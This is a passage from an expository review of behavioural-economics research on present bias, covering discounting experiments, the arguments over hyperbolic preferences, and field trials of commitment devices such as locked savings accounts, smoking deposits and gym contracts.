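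People who put a low value on a mirror tended to do the same for the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34 after Enke and colleagues allowed for differences between the questions. Other researchers found a correlation about as strong when they gave the same people identical money choices several months apart. Both of Enke and colleagues' tasks used price lists, so some of their correlation might come from habits in filling out the lists, such as always switching near the middle.

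### Doubt, inconsistency and algebra

In one of two further tests that didn't depend on the mirrors, 645 people made hypothetical choices about delayed money and then said how certain they were that they had stated their true valuation. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers. As the delay rose from about one month to seven years, the implied yearly discount fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful answers and 2 in the confident ones.

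Participants also completed two of the lists twice during the session. Their answers differed in 60% of these repeats, though even moving the switch by one $2 row counted as a difference. When people had no doubts and repeated their answer exactly, the yearly discount fell with delay only a tenth as fast as in the other answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the fall comes from errors. This assumes that confident, consistent people have the same tastes as everybody else, which the experiment couldn't establish.

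A version with 500 people used real food-delivery vouchers as rewards. Unlike money, each voucher was valid for only seven days, so people couldn't choose freely when to use it. This makes the saving-and-borrowing objection much weaker. Answers people were unsure of were again more hyperbolic, with an estimated beta of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for confident answers. The apparent present bias still largely disappeared among people who were sure of their choices.

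The other test made the questions harder. Some participants saw every sum as an expression such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", which equals $40, and others saw the dates in a similar form. All had 25 seconds to answer. Average doubt rose from 22% to 35%, and the discount rate fell more steeply with delay. The harder questions always came with a time limit, so the test can't separate the effects of arithmetic and time pressure. It does show that people can look more hyperbolic when questions are harder to process, even though the payments stay the same.

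Subadditivity followed the same pattern. Splitting an interval in two raised the implied yearly discount by about 8 percentage points for delays and 10 for mirrors. The effect was larger for harder questions and among people who expressed more doubt. Errors therefore seem to cause much of the subadditivity, and perhaps nearly all of it.

### Were the mirrors too confusing?

The mirror method has drawn criticism in research on risk. Oprea had earlier used mirrors to study gambles, comparing a 10% chance of $25 with a certain payment of 10% of $25. People valued the two similarly, and he concluded that much of what economists call attitudes to risk reflects the difficulty of the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on that study, found that 75% of the participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and valued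 the gambles differently from the mirrors.

According to a Data Colada blog post about this reanalysis, confusion could create a false match. People who answer carelessly tend to pick values away from the ends of the scale, so they overvalue small prospects and undervalue large ones in both tasks. About 21% of the participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

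Oprea replied in March 2025 that the pattern remained in the average answers of people who had made no comprehension errors. Both sides' figures can be correct, because the critics emphasised medians, and a minority of very inaccurate answers can shift an average without changing the median.

The criticism matters for delays too. Careless answers to the mirrors would produce the same pattern as the $50 example above, and people who were careless with the mirrors were probably careless with the delays. Even then, errors would still be distorting the discount curve in the delay experiments. It is unclear whether they also distorted it in the simpler experiments of the 1980s and 1990s. A choice between $20 now and $50 in three months is easier to understand than "$42 shrunk 12 times", so those experiments may have contained less error than the mirrors suggest.

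The results on doubt and repeated answers are harder to dismiss, because they come from ordinary questions about delay. They are strong evidence that errors contribute to the hyperbolic shape. The 90% estimate is less certain. A person can both have hyperbolic tastes and make mistakes, and finding the same pattern in a task without delays doesn't rule that out.

### Adding the same delay to both payments

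Insensitivity to the length of a delay doesn't explain static reversals. Someone who chooses between a payment today and a larger one in six months, and then between a payment in six months and a larger one in a year, considers a six-month interval both times. If she misjudges six months, she should misjudge it equally in both choices.

Enke and colleagues included pairs like this, with both payments moved back by four or six months. The implied yearly discount fell by about 4 percentage points in the delay questions. In the mirrors, adding the same number of steps to both options raised it by about 4 points. The fall in the delay questions was no larger among people with more doubts or on harder questions. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend measuring present bias over money by adding an equal delay to both options rather than by fitting a formula to the curve.

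The two methods give very different answers. Enke and colleagues estimated a beta of 0.77 and a delta of 0.98 from the curve, which imply that money loses about 52% of its value a year over the first six months and about 20% a year over the next six. Delaying both payments by six months should therefore have reduced the yearly discount by more than 30 percentage points, but it fell by about 4. This suggests that most of the present bias in the fitted curve isn't real.

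Studies using other formats also find little present bias over money. Enke and colleagues cite Imai, Rutter and Camerer's 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people divide a sum between two dates. These experiments often produce estimates of beta close to 1.

Kirby and Herrnstein found reversals in 34 of 36 people, which is compatible with a small average effect. Even a slight present bias will reverse a choice between two options that are close enough in value, and an experimenter who varies the delays is likely to find such a choice. The count shows that static reversals are easy to produce, but it doesn't measure how strong the underlying bias is.

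People gave different answers on 60% of repeated lists within a single session, so some will also change their answers after a month even if their preferences stay the same. This makes dynamic reversals hard to identify. Random changes should go in both directions, so present bias would show up as an excess of switches towards the earlier payment once it becomes immediate.

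## Asking the same people twice

A person can show a static reversal and still keep to a plan, like the chooser in the earlier example who doubted a promise. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) therefore argue in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that researchers can detect inconsistent planning only by questioning the same people more than once.

Choices made at a single sitting can differ greatly depending on whether the rewards are near or distant. In a 1995 experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, 82% of people preferred a smaller sum to a larger, later one when the smaller sum was immediate, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. To find out how many of the other 63% would have changed their minds, the researchers would have had to ask them again in week 26.

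Asking people twice can also mislead. People who know they can revise their first answer may give it little thought, or say whatever sounds sensible. They may also learn something before they are asked again. Read and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth changed their minds when labour became painful. Almost all the women who switched were first-time mothers, and women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. Other researchers often cite the switch as a case of hyperbolic discounting, but the first-time mothers may not have known how much labour would hurt.

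### Counting the switches

In an early test in 1983, Ainslie and Haendel asked 23 patients in a substance abuse programme to choose in advance between a sum of money on a Friday and 25% more the following Monday, then let them choose again on the Friday. Of the 30 switches, 26 were towards the Friday payment. Sayman and Öncüler used nearly the same design with 38 business students in 2009 and found the opposite, with 66 of 95 switches towards the later payment.

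Read and colleagues suspected that both groups had talked among themselves. Patients might encourage each other to have cash for the weekend, and business students might persuade each other to take the better return. They ran two experiments by email so that people would answer alone.

In one study, 128 people answered questions on four successive Tuesdays. They made choices such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week, and £21 in one week or £22 in two. Each week they repeated the choices whose dates were still to come, and the researchers paid one person in fifteen for one of their choices. On the first Tuesday, people were slightly more likely to take the smaller sum when it was immediate (47%) than when it was further off (38% or 39%). But their choices didn't drift towards the smaller sums as the dates approached. Between the first Tuesday and the day the smaller sum was due, 44 choices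 switched towards it and 42 switched away.

The other experiment offered 201 Americans a choice between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the $20 certificate and twenty switched to the $21 one. The result was similar whether the choice was hypothetical, had a one-in-ten chance of being real or was certain to be real.

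Across both experiments, participants switched towards the sooner reward 63 times and towards the later one 62 times. Read and colleagues calculated that the underlying share of switches towards the sooner reward was probably between 43% and 58%. That range rules out a pattern as lopsided as the one among Ainslie and Haendel's patients, but not a slight present bias.

The British Psychological Society's *Prepared to wait?* (2012), a news item about these experiments, presents them as a challenge to the idea that people favour small rewards now over bigger ones later. The challenge is a good one for small sums of money, but the experiments provide little evidence about immediate pleasure, because someone who receives a gift certificate within the hour may still wait days for whatever they buy with it. Read and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies that found similar responses to immediate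 certificates and to rewards such as food, but a test with food itself would be stronger evidence.

Some defenders of hyperbolic discounting objected that people had remembered their first answers and wanted to look consistent. That would reduce the number of switches, but it doesn't explain why they were evenly split. Two women took the $20 because their circumstances, or what they knew about them, had changed. One said she had remembered her husband's birthday, and the other said she had just given notice at her job and felt short of money.

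### Three questions and two sittings

Halevy combined static and dynamic tests in an experiment with first-year economics students in Vancouver. He ran it in their weekly tutorials so that nobody had to make a special trip to collect a payment. Each student filled in two lists of choices between $100 on one date and sums from $99 to $110 a week later. The $100 was immediate in one list and four weeks away in the other. Four weeks later, the students filled in the list for an immediate $100 again, without seeing their earlier answers. They also completed all three lists with a tenth of the money. Halevy paid most students from the $10 lists and a few, chosen at random, from the $100 lists.

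Researchers test stationarity by comparing the two lists from the first sitting. They test time invariance by comparing the immediate lists from the two sittings, and time consistency by comparing the two lists about weeks four and five.

In this experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's earlier or later choice about weeks four and five would count. A student might have given matching answers just to avoid that gamble. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment. Students knew only that there would be another part five weeks later, and only their new answers counted for that payment. The results were similar.

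*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a comparable experiment with 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one, so the most anyone could earn was about three days' wages. Participants made one division for the next day and a month away, and another for two and three months away. Two months later, researchers returned unexpectedly, showed participants their division for the second pair of dates and let them change it.

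The table shows the share of people with each pattern of answers. Any difference between two answers counts as a change. Halevy's figures are for the $100 lists.

| Pattern | Halevy, 117 students | Halevy, 59 students | Janssens and colleagues, 240 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and consistent | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Not stationary, but consistent | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Stationary, but inconsistent | 21% | 20% | 20% |
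| Neither | 31% | 37% | 24% |

A researcher who predicted inconsistency from the first sitting alone would have been wrong about everyone in the middle two rows, who make up 34% and 25% of Halevy's students and 39% of the Nigerian adults. Static reversals are therefore a poor guide to which people will change their plans, even when static and dynamic reversals are about equally common.

Halevy reports that at least half of his students were time consistent. This is true if a difference of $1, one step on the list, counts as no change. With that allowance, 60% were consistent in the main experiment and 56% in the smaller one. Without it, the shares were 48% and 42%. About three-quarters of the consistent students in the main experiment were also stationary. Among the inconsistent students, 41% were stationary without the allowance and 51% with it, but in the smaller experiment the share was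 only a little over a third.

Very few students behaved like a hyperbolic chooser who applies the same curve on every date. Such a person would be less patient about an immediate $100 than about a distant $100, and equally impatient at both sittings. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 did exactly this. These counts are probably too low, because one careless answer breaks the pattern, but the $1 allowance doesn't raise them.

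The averages also fit the hyperbola badly. In the main experiment, students wanted $103.68 to delay an immediate $100 by a week, and $104.21 to delay $100 due in four weeks by a week. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that the second figure will be lower. When week four came, they wanted $104.92. That rise of 71 cents could be chance, but the corresponding rise on the $10 lists, from $10.59 to $10.72, was statistically significant. In the smaller experiment it was not. So students showed some sign of becoming more impatient as the money came closer, but not the static pattern usually taken as evidence of present bias.

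### When people are short of cash

Students may become impatient by week four because they have run out of money. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every row of at least one list, as someone out of money might. They made up about a fifth of the sample but almost half (18 of 37) of those whose plans reversed towards the sooner payment.

Janssens and colleagues had better information on this because they had been interviewing the Nigerian households about their finances every week. Unlike the people in the email experiments, the Nigerian adults did shift towards earlier money. At the second visit, about 32% moved vouchers to the sooner date and 12% moved them to the later one. Hyperbolic discounting predicts present bias in both the static and the dynamic comparison, but only 10% of the sample showed it in both.

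The visits took place between planting and harvest, when farmers have expenses and little to sell. Average household financial wealth fell from about 71,000 to 50,000 naira between visits. Among people who had lost more than 80% of their wealth and couldn't easily borrow, 47% moved vouchers towards the sooner date without having shown a matching static reversal, compared with 18% of everyone else.

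This is good evidence that some apparent inconsistency is a response to hardship. It isn't conclusive, because impatient people may also be more likely to use up their savings and credit. The earliest vouchers Janssens and colleagues offered were for the next day, so their experiment could miss a bias that applies only to money received immediately.

### Fruit, chocolate and groceries

Two foods are usually available at the same time, but their effects come at different times. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) give an example in which fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy snack is worth 100 when eaten and 100 later. With a beta of 0.5 and no other discounting, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 at the moment of eating, and the snack is worth 100 + 50 = 150. A week ahead, both the immediate and later values are halved, so the fruit is worth 112.5 and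 the snack 100. The chooser therefore plans to eat the fruit but takes the snack when the time comes.

Their snack experiment, which opened this reference, involved 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam who thought somebody was giving away free snacks. Of the 99 who chose fruit a week ahead, 70 switched to an unhealthy snack on the day. Of the 101 who first chose an unhealthy snack, only 5 switched to fruit. The email experiments with money, by contrast, found an even split.

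The employees' plans partly reflected how hungry they were when they made them. Among those choosing a snack for after lunch the following week, 44% picked an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose, and 26% if they had just eaten. But hunger can't explain all the switching. Half of the employees made both choices at the same time of day, when they were presumably about as hungry, and they still switched towards the unhealthy snacks.

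The present-bias explanation assumes that unhealthy snacks offer more immediate pleasure and fewer later benefits. Read and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the experiment didn't measure this. They also suggested that temptation might come from a physical trigger, such as the smell of frying bacon, rather than from how soon the food is available. But people in the experiment saw the snacks on both occasions, so the sight of chocolate alone can't explain the difference.

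Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, did something similar with 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. Customers chose from 20 foods a week ahead, and the stores delivered their selection to their homes for free. When the delivery arrived, the driver unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items for others that had also been available when the customer ordered.

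When the food arrived, 46% of customers exchanged at least one item. The new selections had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Sadoff and colleagues modeled how much people valued different characteristics of food, and rejected the possibility that the changes were random variation around stable tastes. The customers valued fruit and vegetables less on delivery than they had a week earlier.

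The share who changed their minds was close to the 44% of Nigerian adults who revised their vouchers, and lower than the 52% of Halevy's students who were inconsistent on the exact count. The food experiments differ from these because the changes in both were towards richer food. Even so, more than half the customers kept their whole order when a stranger at the door offered them something else.

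### Money and tedious work in the same people

Comparing snack choices in Amsterdam with money choices in Vancouver means comparing different people and methods. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) avoided this by testing the same 102 people in Berkeley, California, with both money and work over seven weeks.

Each task was dull and took a little under a minute. People either copied a row of blurry Greek letters by clicking on a screen or cleared four rows of the computer game Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between weeks two and three. The exchange rate varied, so each task they did in week two saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week three. In week two, when some of the work was due that day, they faced the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then randomly picked one division from either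 week to be carried out.

Everyone who finished received $100 in week seven, however they had arranged the work. Everyone also had to do a few tasks each week before deciding anything, so they knew how tedious the tasks were and couldn't avoid logging on by moving all the work to another week. People can't save or borrow tasks as they can money, so the usual objection to money experiments applies much less here.

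People assigned about 9% more work to week two when choosing a week ahead than when choosing on the day. Someone who had planned 25 tasks would do about 23, saving about two minutes. With cash payments, the same people showed almost no present bias. The published version, *Working over Time* (2015), reports the same contrast.

Halevy objected that people made their first choices in the laboratory and the later ones online, so their surroundings changed along with the timing. He also objected that the earlier and later choices had different chances of being carried out, which might have affected the answers. When Augenblick and colleagues removed that difference in a follow-up experiment, the gap between early and late choices was significant only when the penalty for postponing work was highest.

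Random selection may also hide some present bias. If only one of many choices will count, even a choice about today's work may not take effect. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If that result holds up, many experiments have underestimated present bias by carrying out one choice at random.

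The meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer found little present bias over money, but in experiments on effort the average beta was clearly below 1. This difference shrank when they corrected for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers or journals to publish some results more readily than others. Estimates for money also depended on how long people had to wait for a payment that was supposed to be immediate.

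The contrast between money and effort appears in the same people and across many studies, but it may be smaller than published figures indicate. Present bias may also differ among rewards other than money. In 2022, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found different degrees of present bias for money, healthy food and unhealthy food.

### Predicting one's own choices

The experiments described so far don't show whether people foresee their reversals. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin measured this directly in an experiment published in 2019. They asked participants how many tedious tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They also asked them to predict what they would choose when those dates came. The participants did less work than they had predicted. According to Sadoff and colleagues, the participants seemed to understand less than a quarter of their self-control problems,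 which makes them close to naive.

Anastassia Fedyk extended the method in 2024 to predictions about other people. Participants foresaw other people's present bias better than their own, so they were at least partly aware that it exists.

Both experiments paid for the work later, and their calculations assumed that people were equally present-biased about money and effort. *Estimating Present Bias and Sophistication over Effort and Money* drops that assumption. In this online experiment, 115 people worked on three consecutive days and received all their pay on the third. They chose how many jobs to do at five different wages, and each extra job required one more transcription task than the job before. Comparing choices about work due the same day with choices about work due later reveals present bias about effort. Present bias about money can be detected by comparing choices made on the third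 day, when the pay is due, with earlier ones.

The table gives the estimates of beta, which varied with the details of the calculation.

| What people were choosing or predicting | Estimated beta |
|---|---|
| Their actual choices about effort | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Their predictions of those choices | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Their actual choices about money | 0.95 to 1.09 |

People chose about 4.2 (14%) more tasks for a future day than for the same day. Their predictions implied a difference of 3.1 tasks. They therefore anticipated the direction of their bias and much of its size, showing far more foresight than Augenblick and Rabin found.

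The old assumption about money doesn't explain the disagreement, because when the researchers applied it to their own data, it made people look more aware of their bias. A more likely reason is the short interval, since it is easier to predict how one will feel tomorrow than in several weeks. The experiment also paid a 20 pence bonus for accurate predictions, but this probably gave people little reason to work harder just to match their predictions.

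People varied a good deal in their choices about money. Roughly equal numbers were biased towards the present and towards the future, so an average beta near 1 doesn't mean that everyone was consistent.

### A consistent person who usually changes her mind

New information can make people switch mostly in one direction even if their preferences never change, so this pattern is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems.

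Suppose that on 70% of days a woman would be slightly better off with chocolate, by 1 unit of satisfaction, counting its later effects as well as the immediate pleasure. On the other 30% she would be better off with fruit, by 4 units, perhaps because she has an upset stomach. A week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be. On average the fruit is better by

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5

so she orders fruit. On the day she can see how she feels, and 70% of the time she switches to chocolate. An experimenter who tested many people like her would see most of them switch to chocolate and nobody switch to fruit.

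Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky (2026) analysed this problem for experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again. If researchers record only which option people pick, the same reversals can fit several explanations, depending on what people learned between the two choices. Even if equal numbers of people switch in each direction, they may still be present-biased, because new information could hide the bias.

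The remedy is to measure how strongly people prefer each option, for example by asking how much money would persuade them to swap. A week ahead, the woman would need compensation worth 0.5 to give up the fruit. On the day, she would pay 1 to have chocolate 70% of the time and demand 4 to give up the fruit the rest of the time. Her average valuation on the day is the same as her valuation in advance. Now suppose that present bias adds 1 to the appeal of chocolate whenever it is immediate. On average, she would then prefer chocolate by

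0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5

on the day, although she still preferred fruit by 0.5 a week earlier. New information that she had correctly allowed for can't produce that shift.

This test works only if money is worth the same to the person on both occasions. That is a reasonable assumption when someone is choosing a snack, but not when a farmer has spent most of her savings in the meantime. The test also requires realistic expectations. First-time mothers who underestimate the pain of labour will, on average, value anaesthesia more on the day than they did beforehand, even without present bias.

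Ericson and Laibson suggest separating preferences from circumstances by asking people in advance what they would like to choose in a particular situation, making it clear that the answer isn't binding. If the woman says she would want chocolate on a day when she feels well, and she later takes it on such a day, her preferences haven't changed. To use this method, researchers have to know which circumstances matter and record them at the second sitting.

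People with consistent preferences could in principle have produced the Amsterdam snack results. But if each fruit chooser had a 70% chance of preferring an unhealthy snack on the day, her preference for fruit on the remaining days would have to be more than 7/3 times as strong as her preference for the unhealthy snack. It is hard to see why an apple would matter that much on an ordinary afternoon. If some employees would have switched every time, new information can't explain their behaviour, because they had nothing to learn. Present bias is the more plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

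The experiments that varied wages are less exposed to this problem, because they show how much work people will do for a given amount of money. Unrealistic expectations are still a difficulty, since someone who always expects to have more free time tomorrow will both plan and predict more work than she does. Such mistakes are less likely in an experiment over three consecutive days than in one over seven weeks, but people can misjudge how much free time they will have even the next afternoon.

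## Trials of commitment devices

People who foresee even part of their present bias have a reason to limit their future choices. Economists test whether they do so by offering them real commitment devices and counting how many accept.

Some devices, such as a savings account that allows no withdrawals before Christmas, block an option. Others leave the option open but attach a fine. Laibson gives the example of an academic who promises to pay three colleagues $1,000 each if he misses Friday's deadline for a draft. Softer devices, such as a label on a savings account or a default that takes effort to change, make the tempting choice less comfortable without making it more expensive.

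In Ericson and Laibson's definition, people have a taste for commitment only if they strictly prefer fewer options for reasons that involve nobody else. A smoker who flushes her cigarettes qualifies, but a general who burns the bridge behind his army doesn't, because he wants to convince the enemy that his soldiers can't retreat.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) collected take-up rates from 33 studies of devices that were free to accept and had no financial upside. The table gives the averages. "Other stakes" includes course grades and access to food.

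| Type of device | Own money at stake | Researchers' money at stake | Other stakes | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines the user | 22% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Blocks an option | 42% | 63% | 43% | 45% |

People seem more willing to accept a commitment device when they are risking money the researchers have just given them, although the studies differed in many other ways.

Most of the trials below compare everyone who was offered a device with a similar group who wasn't. Comparing users with non-users can't show whether a device works, because people who want one may differ from people who don't. If the offer changes nothing for those who refuse it, dividing the difference between the groups by the take-up rate gives the effect on users. For example, if a third of the people offered a device use it, an average rise of 2% across the group means a rise of about 6% among users.

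### Deadlines and work targets

In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported an experiment in which 51 business students set their own deadlines for three papers. Late papers lost marks. The students could have made all three papers due on the last day of the course and still finished them early, but 37 chose earlier deadlines for at least some of the papers. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) cite this result in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* as early evidence of demand for commitment.

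Another class, whose teacher had imposed evenly spaced deadlines, got better marks. This comparison is weak because Ariely and Wertenbroch hadn't assigned students to the classes at random. In a second experiment, they randomly assigned 60 paid proofreaders to different deadlines. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own found fewer, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest. Setting their own deadlines therefore helped people, but they didn't space them as well as they could have. In 2020, Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman found that students also wanted deadlines, but having them didn't make the students more likely to complete the tasks.

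Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) tested fines on about a hundred data-entry workers in India. The workers normally earned a fixed rate for each accurate entry. On some days they could choose a target, and if they missed it they earned only half the usual rate for that day's work. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so someone who cared only about pay would set it at zero. Workers chose a positive target on about 36% of occasions. Offering the choice raised output by about 2% on average, or about 6% for each day a worker chose a positive target.

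These workers also entered more data as payday approached, as expected from present bias when the reward for work comes later. Those with the largest payday effects were the most likely to set targets, but Carrera and colleagues point out that this link appeared only after the workers had repeated experience of the contracts. Their first choices seem to have been partly mistakes. The trial is therefore unusually good evidence that some people learn about their own inconsistency and act on that knowledge. It is also a reason for caution about the many trials that make the offer only once.

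### Savings that clients can't withdraw

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a locked savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a target date or amount and couldn't withdraw anything until they reached it, except in an emergency such as an illness or a death in the family. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Clients didn't have to make further deposits.

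The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. Bank staff visited 842 people to talk about saving and offer the new account. They gave 466 others the same talk without the offer, and left the remaining 469 alone. Of those 842 people, 710 received the offer, and 202 of them (28%) opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people assigned to receive the offer than among those left alone. The difference was about 80% of their original balance. The estimated increase for account holders was 1,715 pesos. The money did not come from clients' other accounts at the same bank, although it might have come from savings elsewhere.

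The evidence is weaker in the comparison with people who heard only the talk. The difference in average savings was 288 pesos, which could easily be chance. A few large savers can distort an average, so Ashraf and colleagues also measured the share of people who increased their savings by more than 20%. The offer raised this share by a statistically significant 6.4 percentage points compared with the talk alone.

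About half of the accounts never received a second deposit. But clients left the money locked up in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. Some gave up a slightly better interest rate to do so, which suggests that they valued the restriction itself.

Before the offer, the researchers had asked everyone whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then asked the same question about six and seven months. About 28% were more patient about the later pair, which is the usual static reversal, and 20% were less patient about it. Women with the usual reversal were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account, though the estimate was only marginally significant. For men the difference was about 5 points and could be chance. Similar questions about rice and ice cream didn't predict take-up. Ice cream is hard to resist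 and quick to eat, so if temptation were behind the demand for the account, the answers about ice cream should have predicted take-up at least as well as the answers about money.

Clients may also have wanted to keep money away from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of follow-up work by the same researchers, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent about 1,460 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account. Such a woman may have consistent preferences over time and want the lock because it protects her savings from her husband. But in the original trial, single women were at least as likely as married women to open an account, so protecting savings from husbands can't be the whole explanation.

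### Deposits against smoking and drinking

Giné and colleagues worked with the same Philippine bank on a savings account that penalized smokers who failed to quit. They recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them the account, which paid no interest. After six months, account holders would get their money back if they passed a urine test for nicotine. Otherwise, the bank would give it to charity. Most of those offered the account could have a collector visit every week to take further deposits.

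Eighty-three people, or 11%, signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on six months of cigarettes. Two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their money. Those who failed had made about 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, so they had less to lose.

The researchers tested people again after a year, with almost no warning and no money at stake. They estimate that 9% to 15% would have passed without the offer, and that the offer raised this share by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Both ranges depend on what they assumed about people who missed the test. Pocket-sized pictures of diseased lungs and similar images had little effect, although almost everyone accepted them.

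People who refused the account contributed a surprising amount to this success. In the largest wave of the trial, 49 of the 515 people offered the account accepted it. If everyone who missed the test was still smoking, 11.5% of those offered the account had quit after a year, compared with 8.5% of the control group. But only about 9 of the 49 users passed. Even if none of them would have quit without the account, they would explain only 1.7 of the 3 percentage points between the groups. The rest must come from chance or from some effect of the offer on people who turned it down. Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the account may have made quitting seem more achievable. If so, dividing the overall effect by take-up would greatly exaggerate the account's effect on its users.

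It is also hard to know which part of the device worked. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, notes that the effect may have come from the money at stake or from frequent contact with deposit collectors. Take-up was 12% among people who could use a deposit collector and 4% among those who couldn't.

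In a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, Frank Schilbach (2019) offered a commitment device to reduce drinking. The drivers visited an office each day and took a breath test. Some received a payment whatever the result, and others earned more if they were sober. Drivers randomly given the incentives for sobriety were sober more often during the day and saved more.

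Schilbach also let participants choose between money that depended on being sober and money with no conditions. Carrera and colleagues report that between 31% and 55% preferred the conditional payment when the amounts were equal. Some men chose it even when it paid less. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, singles out this trial as an exception, since people rarely agree to pay a significant price to reduce their own options. A man who gives up money for such an incentive presumably wants help staying sober and is unlikely to be accepting the offer just to be polite.

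### Save More Tomorrow

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan (2004) is probably the most successful of the softer devices. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. In the first trial, at an American manufacturing company, Thaler and Benartzi offered the plan to 207 employees who were unwilling to raise their contributions immediately by as much as an adviser suggested. Of these, 162 (78%) joined. Ashraf and colleagues report that members' savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. Thaler and Benartzi didn't assign the offer at random, so it is unclear how much these people would have saved without it.

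The plan is a very weak commitment, because employees can undo it by filling in a single form, as Giné and colleagues point out. They attribute its success to employees' tendency to stay with whatever arrangement is already in place and to their dislike of seeing their pay fall, which the plan avoids by taking the money from a pay rise. Present bias may even help, because cancelling takes effort today and an employee can always put it off until next week.

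People who join the plan give up almost no freedom, so they can join without believing they have a self-control problem. The plan's popularity is therefore poor evidence that people want to bind themselves.

### Penalties too small to work

A fine helps only if it is large enough to change what the person does. Suppose a saver gives up 10 units of satisfaction today by making a deposit and gains 12 later. With a beta of 1/2, the later benefit feels like 6 on the day, so she skips the deposit. She can agree in advance to a fine that she would pay later if she skips it. The fine must be at least 8 to make her deposit, because half of 12 + 8 is 10. But if she expects her beta to be 0.7, she will think a fine of 3 is enough, since 0.7 × 15 is 10.5. On the day, the benefit and the fine together feel like only 7.5, so she skips the deposit and later pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than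 if she had no device.

In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), John argues that people often mistakenly choose commitments too weak to work. She ran a trial of a savings account with about 900 low-income people in the Philippines. The account required regular instalments, and clients chose their own penalty for stopping. About 27% of those offered the account opened one, and 55% of these clients defaulted and paid the penalty. Many had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

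According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, the offer nevertheless led to a large increase in average bank savings, roughly three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals. The obligation to keep depositing evidently helped the clients who met it a great deal. But a bank that looked only at average savings could easily miss that most of its clients had paid for a device that didn't work for them.

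In 2021, Liang Bai and colleagues reported a similar failure, but without the impressive average result. They offered patients with high blood pressure in rural India several contracts to encourage them to visit a doctor. Patients put up their own money and got the benefit only if they made their visits. Carrera and colleagues put take-up at 14%, though it was considerably higher for some contracts. The contracts had no detectable effect on visits or health, and many patients paid for one and then didn't go.

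Bai and colleagues estimated that patients had an average beta of 0.37 but expected it to be 0.8. People like this recognize enough of their present bias to want some commitment, but underestimate it too much to choose one that will work. If there were no surprises, a completely naive person would not have accepted the contract, and a completely sophisticated person would not have accepted it and then failed to follow through. Unexpected events could also explain some of the missed visits, since a patient may sign a sensible contract and then fall ill or have to work.

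No single design avoids all these problems. J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no product suits everyone.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people accept commitment contracts because they want to change their behaviour. They asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Most members also considered thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. Unusually, members could also choose $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times.

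| Threshold | Chose the contract for more visits | Chose the contract for fewer visits | Chose "fewer" among those who chose "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

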